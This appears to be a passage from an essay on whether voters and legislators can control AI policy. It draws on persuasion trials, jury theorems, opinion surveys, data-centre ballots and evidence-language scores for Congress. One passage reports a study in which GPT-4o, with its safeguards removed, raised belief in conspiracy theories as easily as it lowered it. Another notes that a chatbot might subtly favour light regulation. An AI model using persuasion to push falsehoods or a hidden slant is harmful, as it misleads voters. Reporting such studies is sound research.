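The model fits an AI regulator better than it fits voters. Testing staff who let AI examine each new system might make good decisions for years while no longer building the general understanding their successors would need. By contrast, a voter's reward for learning about politics has always been tiny, because one vote almost never decides an election. People who follow politics mostly do it out of interest or duty, and a good chatbot would not necessarily weaken either motive.

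### Persuasion and correction

Chatbots can change political opinions, at least among people who agree to talk to them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models that made the most factual claims in a conversation were the most persuasive. Training or instructing a model to be more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate, which is a concern if we want debate to favor the better argument. Tailoring the message to the individual added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on tailoring mixed, with gains of about three percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

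The same ability can correct false beliefs. In a trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then answered that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. False claims are usually easier to make than to refute, but a chatbot can write a refutation in seconds and fit it to the evidence a particular person finds convincing. The result suggests that many people will follow a detailed argument when it addresses their own reasons.

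However, the method does not favour the truth by itself. Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. The method's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the companies that run chatbots, or the governments that regulate them, insist on accuracy.

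Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that nobody has instructed to persuade them. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied this ordinary use around Britain's 2024 general election. In its survey of 2,499 people, 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the election for information relevant to their vote. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the institute then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, who researched political issues either by talking to a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups improved by about the same amount at telling true statements from false ones. This held across issues, models and instructions to the models.

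That is a good result for chatbots, and the trials test political learning from AI as directly as Shaw and Nave's experiments test surrender. The result does not conflict with Melumad and Yun's findings, because people can learn the same facts from a chatbot and still understand them less deeply. The trials did not test whether people could follow an argument with many conditions. Participants were also told to look for political information, which many people never do. A chatbot does at least answer the question someone asks, whereas a feed's algorithm determines whether they see politics at all.

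### The same advisers for everyone

Millions of people now ask questions of the same few AI systems, and Yang and colleagues think this is already making ideas more alike. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures", in which everyone frames problems and weighs evidence in similar ways. The most direct evidence comes from a study of essay writing by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). It found that essays written with ChatGPT were more alike than essays written without it, though the study had only 54 participants.

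Convergence can harm a group even when it helps every member. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose they all follow the same chatbot, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Each person is much more likely to be right, but the majority is wrong about five times as often, because everyone makes the same mistakes and they no longer cancel out.

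Real voters were never this independent. In the 1950s, much of America watched the same two or three television networks, and members of a party have always tended to share its errors. If voters already make many of the same mistakes, an accurate adviser they all share is an improvement.

AI could also push people apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that chatbots will harden people's existing views by agreeing with them in private. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people using AI-powered search on political topics asked more questions that favoured their own side than people using conventional search did. Convergence and fragmentation could occur at once, for instance if chatbots gave everyone the same account of what the debate was about and then supported whichever side each user preferred. Yang and colleagues treat convergence as already under way and fragmentation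 as a possibility.

Training might strengthen either effect, since new models learn from text that people wrote with the help of older ones. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes how an AI report of an event could spread through other AI systems until it looked like established fact. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) studies such loops mathematically and notes that little research has examined when they become unstable.

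Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people who work on AI safety should care about this because the institutions under strain are the ones that have to govern AI. Unlike in most other subjects, the companies that new AI rules would bind also make the chatbots that voters, journalists and some officials use to understand those rules. If a chatbot's answers slightly favoured light regulation, perhaps only because of the text it learned from, the slant would reach all its users at once. Asking another company's chatbot would protect a voter against one firm's bias, but not against a bias shared by the whole industry.

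## How much voters need to understand to control AI policy

A slanted chatbot or a feed without news can reduce voters' control over AI policy only if that control depends on understanding the policy. Political scientists have argued for a century about how much voters' control over policy depends on understanding it.

### Why most voters learn little

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard explanation of voters' ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). One vote almost never decides an election, so studying the issues is very unlikely to change which government a voter gets. Downs argued that everyone benefits from an informed electorate, but each person has to do all the work of informing themselves, so each has a motive to leave that work to others (quoted by the economics blogger DBx, 2017). OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* calls this rational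 ignorance.

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate was worth $1,000 to that voter, choosing correctly was worth less than a hundredth of a cent to them. But if the better candidate was worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, the same vote was worth $5,000 to the country, which could justify several evenings of reading for a voter who cares about other people. Rational ignorance therefore explains the behaviour of selfish voters better than that of public-spirited ones.

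Downs's argument applies as much to a keen reader in 1957 as to a TikTok user today, so the decline of reading cannot be the main reason voters know little about policy.

Public-spirited voters still have to decide which of many subjects to study. The American journalist Walter Lippmann centred his case against what he called the "omnicompetent citizen" on this problem. In *The phantom public*, Lippmann (1925) admitted that although he followed public affairs for a living, he could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question. He had never met anyone who could, including presidents and professors of political science. He argued that people trust doctors without knowing medicine, and could trust a senator without being able to pass an exam on an agricultural bill.

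According to Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, Lippmann wanted experts to give elected officials accurate facts and to stay out of the decisions. On this reading, the public would step in occasionally, mainly at elections, to keep those officials or vote them out. Later scholars often cast Lippmann as an enemy of democracy who wanted experts to rule, and the philosopher John Dewey as the opponent who defended the public. Schudson traced this story largely to American intellectuals of the 1980s and 1990s. Dewey had reviewed Lippmann's books favourably, and Lippmann never answered the book Dewey wrote in response.

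Dewey expected more of the public. He thought that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it, and that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with private interests. In his view, citizens had to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, though they did not have to do the research themselves. That requires much less than mastering a subject, but more than voting yes or no every few years.

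Both men relied on people noticing some sign that things were going wrong. Patients can often tell that a treatment has failed, and a tight shoe hurts. But a badly designed safety test for an AI system may hurt nobody until the system fails.

### How cues replace knowledge

In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance measures. The insurance industry spent about $60 million on what was then the most expensive campaign in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used a survey of these voters to test whether a cue could make up for not knowing what was in the measures.

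Lupia, a political scientist, grouped voters by how many questions they could answer about the measures and by whether they knew which side the insurance industry was on. He used the voters who did well on the questions and knew the industry's position as the benchmark. The last two columns of the table show how far the voting of people who knew little about the measures differed from that benchmark. The yes-vote figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *STATE ELECTION RETURNS*.

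| Measure | Main backer | Yes vote | Gap if voters knew the industry's position | Gap if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 41.0% | 0.5 points | 27.8 points |
| Proposition 101 | A dissident insurer | 13.3% | 2.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Proposition 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner | 51.1% | 0.6 points | 49.4 points |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | 25.3% | 0.0 points | 17.8 points |
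| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | 46.7% | 2.0 points | 34.8 points |

Knowing the insurance industry's position apparently substituted for a great deal of study. But the near-perfect match is partly due to how Lupia scored knowledge. People earned points for leaving wrong options blank, so somebody who guessed or skipped a question could count as well informed. Knowing the industry's position still helped a lot when only the options people chose are counted. The gaps grow to between 3 and 8 points for voters who knew it, compared with 11 to 36 points for those who did not.

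By either scoring method, people who knew little but had the cue also voted more like the benchmark group than people who knew a lot but lacked it. But nobody assigned the cue at random, and voters who noticed where the insurers stood may have differed in other ways, such as distrusting big companies. Voting like well-informed people is also a modest standard. In California's 2008 vote on Proposition 7, a renewable energy measure, people who knew basic facts about the measure were no better than others at choosing the side that matched their preferences.

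In later work with Mathew McCubbins, Lupia described when people can learn from someone else's advice. They must believe that the adviser knows the subject, and either that the adviser wants what they want or that the adviser would suffer for lying. These beliefs must also be true, or the advice will mislead them. A known opponent can be as useful as a friend. Drivers who wanted cheaper insurance could guess that they would probably benefit from any proposal the insurers were spending money to defeat.

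The insurers understood this and passed some of their money through groups that looked like consumer organisations. Kang (2003), a legal scholar, blamed confusion in such votes on a shortage of cues and proposed strengthening them. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* argues instead that shortcuts cannot overcome voters' ignorance and sometimes make it worse. The California result supports Kang's view when the interests are clear and voters can see who is paying.

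Cues about AI are harder to interpret. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most capable models, and a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for such models. A voter who always opposed OpenAI's position would have rejected licensing and supported the bill, though both were meant to make AI safer. Scientists offered no simple cue either, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, took opposite sides on SB 1047. Voters could still follow an organisation whose record they trusted, but they would need some way to know whether its judgement on AI was good.

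### When a majority knows better than its members

Some theorists think that an electorate can choose well even if the typical voter is only slightly more likely than a coin flip to pick the right option. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and each person independently has the same probability *p* of choosing it. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below it.

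With 101 voters, a majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so its chance of being right is

P = Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*),

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* voters are right.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 66% | over 99.9% |
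| 48% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Voters could therefore reach the right result as a group even though each has good reason to learn almost nothing. The theorem also implies that a decline in reasoning would matter mainly if it pushed each voter's chance of being right below 50 per cent. In an electorate of millions, a fall from 55 to 52 per cent would make no practical difference, but a fall from 52 to 48 per cent would turn near-certain success into near-certain failure.

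In real elections, people who rely on the same evidence, or the same chatbot, tend to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot does not prevent this.

Suppose that on 70 per cent of questions the shared evidence points the right way, and each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right. On the other 30 per cent the evidence misleads, and that chance falls to 40 per cent. The average voter is then right 54 per cent of the time (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40). If voters were independent, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 79 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among a million would almost always be right. With shared evidence, 101 voters are right only about 69 per cent of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 70 per cent, because the majority is usually wrong when the evidence misleads.

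*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large group whose members' opinions are correlated can still converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule, if the average correlation between members shrinks as the group grows. Voters could copy their friends, for instance, as long as there were many separate circles of friends. Fragmented media might even help by giving people different sources, though it could also leave each person worse informed.

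In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued that a diverse group can solve problems better than a smaller group of abler people who all think alike. She reasoned that nobody knows in advance which questions a country will face or whose perspective will help, so the safest course is to include everyone. But her argument depends on people exchanging reasons before they vote, so the decline of long-form deliberation would damage her case for democracy much more than Lupia's, whose voters only had to know which side the insurers were on.

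Jason Brennan replied in *Against Democracy* (2016) that voters make systematic mistakes, which do not cancel out, and that people with more political knowledge should perhaps have more power. But it is difficult to decide who those people are. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but holds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt. On AI, employees of the companies that need regulating have much of the relevant knowledge.

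The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters even judge results well. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argued that most people vote from group loyalty and punish governments for events that no government controls. In their most famous example, they estimated that shark attacks off New Jersey in 1916 reduced President Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the case in 2018 and found little sign that shark attacks generally affect elections. Achen and Bartels's broader argument does not depend on this example, and it raises doubts about Lippmann's hope that the public could at least throw out the people responsible for a disaster. Voters might punish a government for an AI accident it could not have stopped, or re-elect one that avoided an accident only by luck.

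### What people want from AI rules

Surveys show that people have a clear general preference for regulating AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Most people in every country agreed that AI requires regulation. It is easy to agree with such a general statement, because respondents don't have to weigh regulation against anything they would give up.

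Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that favoured safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other two features.

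That 12-point gap understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals put the same aim first. If the features varied independently, this was true of half the pairs, and people chose the safety-first proposal in about 62 per cent of the others. In China the preference for safety was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Americans leaned towards government authority over company self-regulation but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

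It is less clear whether knowledge changes what people want. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who took an interest in AI and looked for information were more aware of European regulation, but this did not directly translate into support for it. Both results are correlations, and people may read about AI because they already worry about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) linked Americans' concern about AI to their use of chatbots, their trust in science and their general attitude to precaution. Some of the differences between voters therefore probably reflect values that reading more about AI would not change.

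The public lacks AI experts' technical knowledge and is much less optimistic about AI, but the two groups largely agree on regulation. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17 per cent of the American public and 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do (2026)* found that only 10 per cent of the public and 33 per cent of practitioners had a favourable view of its long-term impact. The surveys sampled different people, so the lower figures do not show that opinion soured. In the Pew survey, well over half of each group worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

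Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favored safety over innovation less strongly than everybody else did. Giving such people more votes, as some readers of Brennan might wish, would probably make AI policy a little less cautious. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how large the risks are, which opinion surveys can't measure.

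These views could change quickly. Lundgren and Tallberg expect them to shift as people experience AI, and compare them to opinions about nuclear power, which have changed sharply after accidents. They surveyed each person only once, so we can't tell how many would give the same answers a month later. Discussion can also shift opinions, and deliberative polls on AI have tested this.

Voters can want safer AI without sustained reasoning, and politicians can see from that which direction to take. But a law that requires tests but lets each company design its own could satisfy many voters who want strict testing.

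### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres, one part of AI policy, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial developments, including data centres.

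The results suggest that people knew what they were voting on. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). People who habitually voted no, or yes to anything on the ballot, would not have produced this pattern. In Wilmington, Ohio, four measures would have rezoned residential land for industry, so opponents of data centres had to work out that they needed to vote no.

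Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that people worried about data centres' noise and their use of water, electricity and land. Residents can notice these problems themselves, just as the wearer in Dewey's example knows where the shoe pinches. They can hear a cooling system, read an electricity bill, and check later whether the data centre was built.

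The votes are weaker evidence about the country as a whole. Towns where many people objected were probably more likely to hold a vote, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine of the 41 were not binding. Opposition does seem to extend beyond those towns, since 71 per cent of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Trapnell reported that Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign and won Ohio's Senate seat. But Democrats did well across the country that night, so the issue may not have decided the race.

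The results show that voters can control a decision about AI infrastructure without understanding how AI works, though nobody in these towns voted on how companies should test a model for dangerous abilities. The results don't show that voters chose well. Data centres also bring jobs and tax revenue, and a ban in one town may move the building to the next.

### Risks that nobody can see yet

Voters tend to reward governments more for dealing with a disaster than for preventing it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A government that prevents an AI accident may also get little credit, because voters can't see an accident that didn't happen.

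The public can still act on remote, technical risks. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The damage was invisible and the chemistry was difficult, but many Americans stopped buying the cans. The government banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. People had a simple warning from scientists, an easy action to take and cheap alternatives such as roll-on deodorant. AI has fewer easy substitutes, and experts disagree more about its dangers.

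Even when voters care about a risk in general, they may not notice the rules that deal with it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, even under governments of different parties. Most voters did not follow the subject, so politicians had little to gain by mastering it and deferred to the managers' expertise. The managers also had lobbyists and seats on the working groups that wrote the rules.

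Culpepper called this "quiet politics" and explained it by salience, or how much attention the public pays to an issue. When an issue becomes salient, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and managers can no longer prevail just by knowing the subject better than anyone else. Money still helps them, but they also have to contend with public anger. For example, companies had a harder time over executive pay once it reached the front pages.

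Advanced AI is likely to have both kinds of politics at once. Job losses, children's use of chatbots and data centres attract attention, but much of what determines whether a safety law works does not. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The tenfold difference could decide whether a company had to report anything, but it would be hard to campaign on. The same is true of rules on who counts as an independent tester, or how soon a company must report a dangerous failure.

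Culpepper's argument may apply less well to AI than to takeovers, because nearly all managers wanted protection from hostile bids, while AI companies disagree about regulation. A firm with a large safety team might welcome a testing rule that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. This disagreement gives officials more than one source of expertise, but the companies could still unite against a rule that hurt them all.

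A public of better readers probably would not solve this problem. Managers won their quiet battles over takeovers in some of the world's most literate countries, and even a diligent citizen has little reason to study thresholds for computing power. Voters need someone who reads the technical rules to warn the public when a loophole matters, and enough people need to hear the warning. Journalists, campaign groups and opposition politicians can do this. A decline in sustained reasoning among those few people would weaken democratic control of AI much more than the same decline among voters. So would a public that no longer follows any news that might carry their warnings.

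## Whether legislators argue less from evidence

Legislators are among the few people whose job includes reading technical rules before they take effect, so a decline in their reasoning would matter even if voters could make good decisions using cues. Nobody has given the same reasoning test to several generations of politicians, so researchers have studied what politicians say in debates, which parliaments have recorded for a century or more.

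### How the EMI score works

The Evidence-Minus-Intuition (EMI) score estimates how much a text uses the language of facts and data rather than that of feeling and belief. In *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) calculated it for more than 8 million speeches made in Congress between 1879 and 2022.

1. They drew up two lists of words. The evidence list has 49 words, including "fact", "data", "proof" and "examine". The intuition list has 35, including "believe", "opinion", "guess" and "common sense". The researchers chose the first few words themselves, used software to find related ones, and kept only those that outside raters thought clearly fitted one list better than the other.

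2. A program called Word2Vec turned each word in the speeches into a vector, which here is a list of 300 numbers. The program learns the numbers by predicting which words appear near each other, so words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors.

3. They averaged the vectors of the words on each list, which gave one vector for evidence and one for intuition. They cut long speeches into passages of about 150 words and averaged the vectors of the main words in each passage.

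4. They compared each passage with each list using cosine similarity. For two vectors **a** and **b**, this is (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

5. They adjusted both similarities for the length of the passage, expressed them in standard deviations from the average, and subtracted the intuition figure from the evidence figure.

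A passage that is 0.5 standard deviations closer than average to the evidence list and 0.2 further than average from the intuition list scores 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. It can get this score without containing any of the listed words, because a word such as "audit" probably has a vector close to that of "investigation".

To check the score, the researchers asked people to rate 592 passages. Given one passage that the raters judged evidence-based and one that they judged intuition-based, the score ranks the two correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was above 79 per cent for most decades since the 1930s, but only about 60 per cent for three of the early decades.

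The score measures style, not whether a statement is true. *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches* (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives examples of speeches with high and low scores. A senator who asked what form a comparative table would take scored high, and a member who paid tribute to a dead colleague scored low, though neither was arguing for anything. Fourteen of the 35 intuition words, such as "lie", "phony" and "propaganda", concern deceit or distrust, so accusing an opponent of lying will tend to lower a member's score, even when the accusation is true.

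Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) revised the score in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*. Three small language models now rate each passage from 0 to 4 on how evidence-based it is and, separately, on how far it relies on belief, anecdote or emotion. The researchers subtract the second rating from the first and average the result across the models. They also use a multilingual system that represents words in context to compare each passage with two new lists of 15 terms and their definitions. They put the results of the two methods on the same scale and average them. The final score orders the human-rated passages correctly 82.5 per cent of the time, a modest improvement.

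### The fall in Congress

On the original score, evidence language in Congress was fairly common until the early twentieth century, became more common from the 1940s and peaked in 1975–76. It then fell almost in a straight line to the lowest level on record. The trend was the same in both parties, although the Republican score fell more sharply in 2021–22. Aroyehun and colleagues found much the same trend when they gave every topic equal weight and when they allowed for changes in word meanings.

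The fitted line falls by 0.032 points per two-year session, or about 0.74 points over the 23 sessions after the peak. This total fall is more than four times the standard deviation of the session averages since 1879. But single passages vary far more than session averages. If a passage's similarities to the two lists are uncorrelated, the standard deviation for single passages is about 1.4 (√2), roughly twice the total fall. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 30 per cent of passages today would still score above the 1975 average.

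The revised score for Congress rises until the late twentieth century, then becomes more volatile, with a recent decline. Both scores suggest that members have lately used less evidence language, but they differ on when the fall began and how steady it was. The revised score matches human ratings more closely, so the original score's straight-line fall since the 1970s may be partly due to its method.

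### Laws, inequality and polarisation

On the original score, Congress passed more laws in sessions with more evidence language. The correlation was 0.80 for the number of laws (on a logarithmic scale), 0.45 for an index of major legislation and 0.84 for an index that combines importance and number. When Aroyehun and colleagues adjusted for polarisation, the public's appetite for regulation and whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, the link remained for both indices but was no longer clear for the number of laws. The indices stop in 2004, which left only 27 sessions to analyse. To go back to 1879, the researchers used the number of patents as a rough substitute for the public's appetite for regulation, and only the link with major legislation remained.

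The share of income going to the richest 1 per cent, a measure of inequality, had a correlation of −0.95 with the score in the previous session. However, any two things that change steadily over the same decades will be strongly correlated. The price of a postage stamp has also risen since the 1970s, and its correlation with the score would probably be nearly as strong. When the researchers accounted for the previous level of inequality, a much smaller link remained. They suggest that a Congress arguing from intuition passes fewer of the laws that would redistribute income, which is possible but untested.

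Polarisation, measured as the gap between the parties' voting records, had a correlation of −0.62 with the score. After allowing for each measure's own past values, polarisation helped to predict the score, but the score did not help to predict polarisation. This fits the idea that the parties moved apart first and then stopped appealing to shared facts. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and the words about deceit make it harder to interpret. Members of hostile parties accuse each other of lying more often, which could lower the score without any change in how much evidence they present.

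The researchers stress that these correlations do not establish causes. Something else, such as the growing power of party leaders, could have reduced both evidence language and the number of laws.

### Individual members

*Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia, September 2026), by the same team, examines individual members rather than whole sessions. It compares the revised score with a standard measure of legislative effectiveness, which reflects how many bills a member introduces, how far those bills advance and how important they are. Between 1973 and 2024, members who used more evidence language tended to be more effective, but the correlation was only 0.141, so differences in evidence language were associated with about 2 per cent of the variation in effectiveness. If both measures followed a bell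 curve, the member who used more evidence language in a randomly chosen pair would be the more effective one about 55 per cent of the time.

The link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, seniority, leadership posts, topics and how much each member spoke. The causation could still run the other way, because a member whose bill reaches the chamber floor has to explain what it does, and such explanations are full of evidence language. Committee chairs, who often present bills, used much more of it than other members, a bigger gap than for any other post in the study. Members of the minority party in each chamber used less, perhaps because they spend more time attacking bills. The researchers adjusted for who chaired a committee, but not for who was presenting a bill.

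In both parties, members whose votes put them further from the political centre used less evidence language. Members who used more of it on the floor also tended to use more on Twitter (a correlation of 0.44), but the same people used less of it on Twitter than in Congress during the same three months. Some of that gap may reflect length, since a tweet has little room for data. Still, it suggests that politicians who are able to argue from evidence can score low because of how they choose to address an audience.

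That choice may affect how the public argues. *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition* describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which found that factual language from politicians on social media drew factual replies, while sincere but unsupported language drew replies of the same kind. The pattern appeared even when the same citizen replied to the same politician on different occasions. Legislators who stop citing evidence may therefore hear less of it from voters.

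### Did the media cause it?

The original score offers little evidence that smartphones caused the decline. It peaked more than thirty years before the first iPhone, and if it then fell at a steady rate, about 70 per cent of the fall came before 2007. Television alone doesn't explain the decline well either, since most American homes acquired a set in the 1950s, while the score was rising. The revised score leaves more explanations possible because its fall began near the end of the century. Cable news or the internet could have contributed to that fall, and smartphones could have added to it.

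Evidence from other countries makes any single cause look less likely. In their international study, Aroyehun and colleagues applied the revised score to 15 million passages from six countries (seven if Germany is counted separately before and after unification).

| Parliament | Years | What happened to the score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1946–2025 | Rose until the late twentieth century, then became volatile, with a recent fall |
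| Germany | 1949–2021 | Rose early in West Germany, then stayed within a narrow range; more variable since unification |
| Italy | 1946–2022 | Highly volatile |
| Iceland | 1946–2023 | Rose steadily |
| Poland | 1990–2025 | Rose after the end of communism, then fell in recent years |
| Turkey | 1982–2022 | Rose under the new constitution, then fell in recent years |

Icelanders have smartphones and social media too, yet their parliament shows no decline. Poland and Turkey have both had bitter struggles over their courts and constitutions, which could explain their declines at least as well as a change in media.

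Within each country, the score was higher in years when experts rated democracy as more deliberative, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.59. Some overlap is almost inevitable, because the experts' ratings partly reflect whether politicians give reasons for their positions. Each measure also helped predict the other a year later. Arguing from evidence may strengthen a democracy, but a decline in democracy may also reduce the use of evidence, because a government that no longer has to persuade anyone has less need of it.

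The best evidence that a medium can change how legislators speak comes from C-SPAN, the American cable network that broadcasts debates in Congress. Broadcasts began in the House of Representatives in 1979 and in the Senate in 1986. *Televised Debates and Emotionality in Politics* (Gennaro and Ash, 2022) found that House speeches became more emotional relative to Senate speeches after the House broadcasts began. *The C-SPAN Effect* (Gennaro and Ash, 2026) used another natural experiment, in which cable companies gave C-SPAN different channel numbers in different places. The channel numbers affected how many people watched but had little to do with politics. House members used more emotive language when more people in their districts watched, especially in competitive seats, which suggests that they were trying to win votes.

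The extra viewers had no effect on concrete measures of members' legislative work. If that holds more generally, speeches can become much more theatrical while the work behind them stays the same. C-SPAN also arrived three years after the original score peaked, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Changes inside Congress fit the date better. In 1971 the House began to record how each member voted on amendments, and in 1973 it opened most committee meetings to the public. These changes gave members more reason to perform for outsiders. Aroyehun and colleagues point out that party leaders also influence who speaks on the floor and can choose people who will repeat the party's message. The timing is weak evidence, though, because much else changed in American politics in the 1970s.

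At about the same time, news broadcasts were giving politicians less time to speak. Daniel Hallin, an American media scholar, found that the average clip of a presidential candidate speaking on network news shrank from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is a drop from about 110 words to fewer than 25, which leaves room for a slogan but not for a claim and the evidence behind it. Politicians who wanted to appear on the evening news therefore had a good reason to prepare slogans long before TikTok existed.

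Quotations from politicians were already getting shorter before television. David Ryfe and Markus Kemmelmeier found that their average length in American newspapers roughly halved between 1892 and 1916. In both media, quotations shrank largely because editors and reporters did more of the explaining themselves, so neither change shows that politicians had become unable to speak at length.

### Simpler language

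Claims that political speech has got stupider usually rest on readability formulas. The best known is the Flesch Reading Ease score, published in 1948:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier texts. A score of 100 suits an average American ten-year-old, and the median article in Harvard's student newspaper scores 54. Splitting every 40-word sentence in a speech into two 20-word sentences raises the speech's score by about 20 points, even if the argument stays the same.

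The Sunlight Foundation's *The changing complexity of congressional speech* (2012) used a version of the formula that gives a school grade. Speech in the Congressional Record, the official record of debates, fell from grade 11.5 in 2005 to 10.6 in early 2012. Shortening the average sentence by a little over two words could account for the whole drop.

Benoit, Munger and Spirling (2019), in *Measuring and Explaining Political Sophistication through Textual Complexity*, developed a formula for the difficulty of political texts. They showed people thousands of pairs of short extracts, mostly from State of the Union addresses, the president's annual message to Congress, and asked which was easier. The features that best predicted the answers were the length of words and sentences, the share of nouns, and how rare the rarest word was in books of the time. The Flesch score rates a sentence from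 1889 about New York's "cession" of land as easier than one by Barack Obama about parents and schools, but the new formula takes account of how unusual "cession" is. The new formula predicted 74.1 per cent of people's choices, only slightly better than the Flesch score's 71.9 per cent.

Measured by the new formula, the addresses have become much easier to understand over two centuries, but the trend since the Second World War is unclear. Some addresses from the early 2000s were about as hard as those of the early 1950s. The older addresses were written documents, whereas modern presidents usually deliver a speech. In seven years between 1945 and 1980, the president gave both a written and a spoken version on the same day. The estimated chance that the spoken version was easier ranged from 54 to 64 per cent, so the move from writing to speech may explain part of the long trend.

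*Dumbing down* (Benoit, Munger and Spirling, 2019) found no such simplification in Supreme Court rulings, the Congressional Record, executive orders, or British party manifestos and broadcasts. It concluded that shorter sentences account for much of the change in traditional readability scores. Executive orders, the president's instructions to federal agencies, have become far harder to read since 2002, and by 2009 the average order had a Flesch score below zero. In Good Authority, a political science website, the researchers attributed this to presidents using orders to make bigger policies, with long justifications and detailed instructions.

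These results count against a general loss of complex argument in government. They also show why readability is a poor test of reasoning, since a simple sentence such as "The model failed the test twice" can be good evidence.

### Measuring the debate itself

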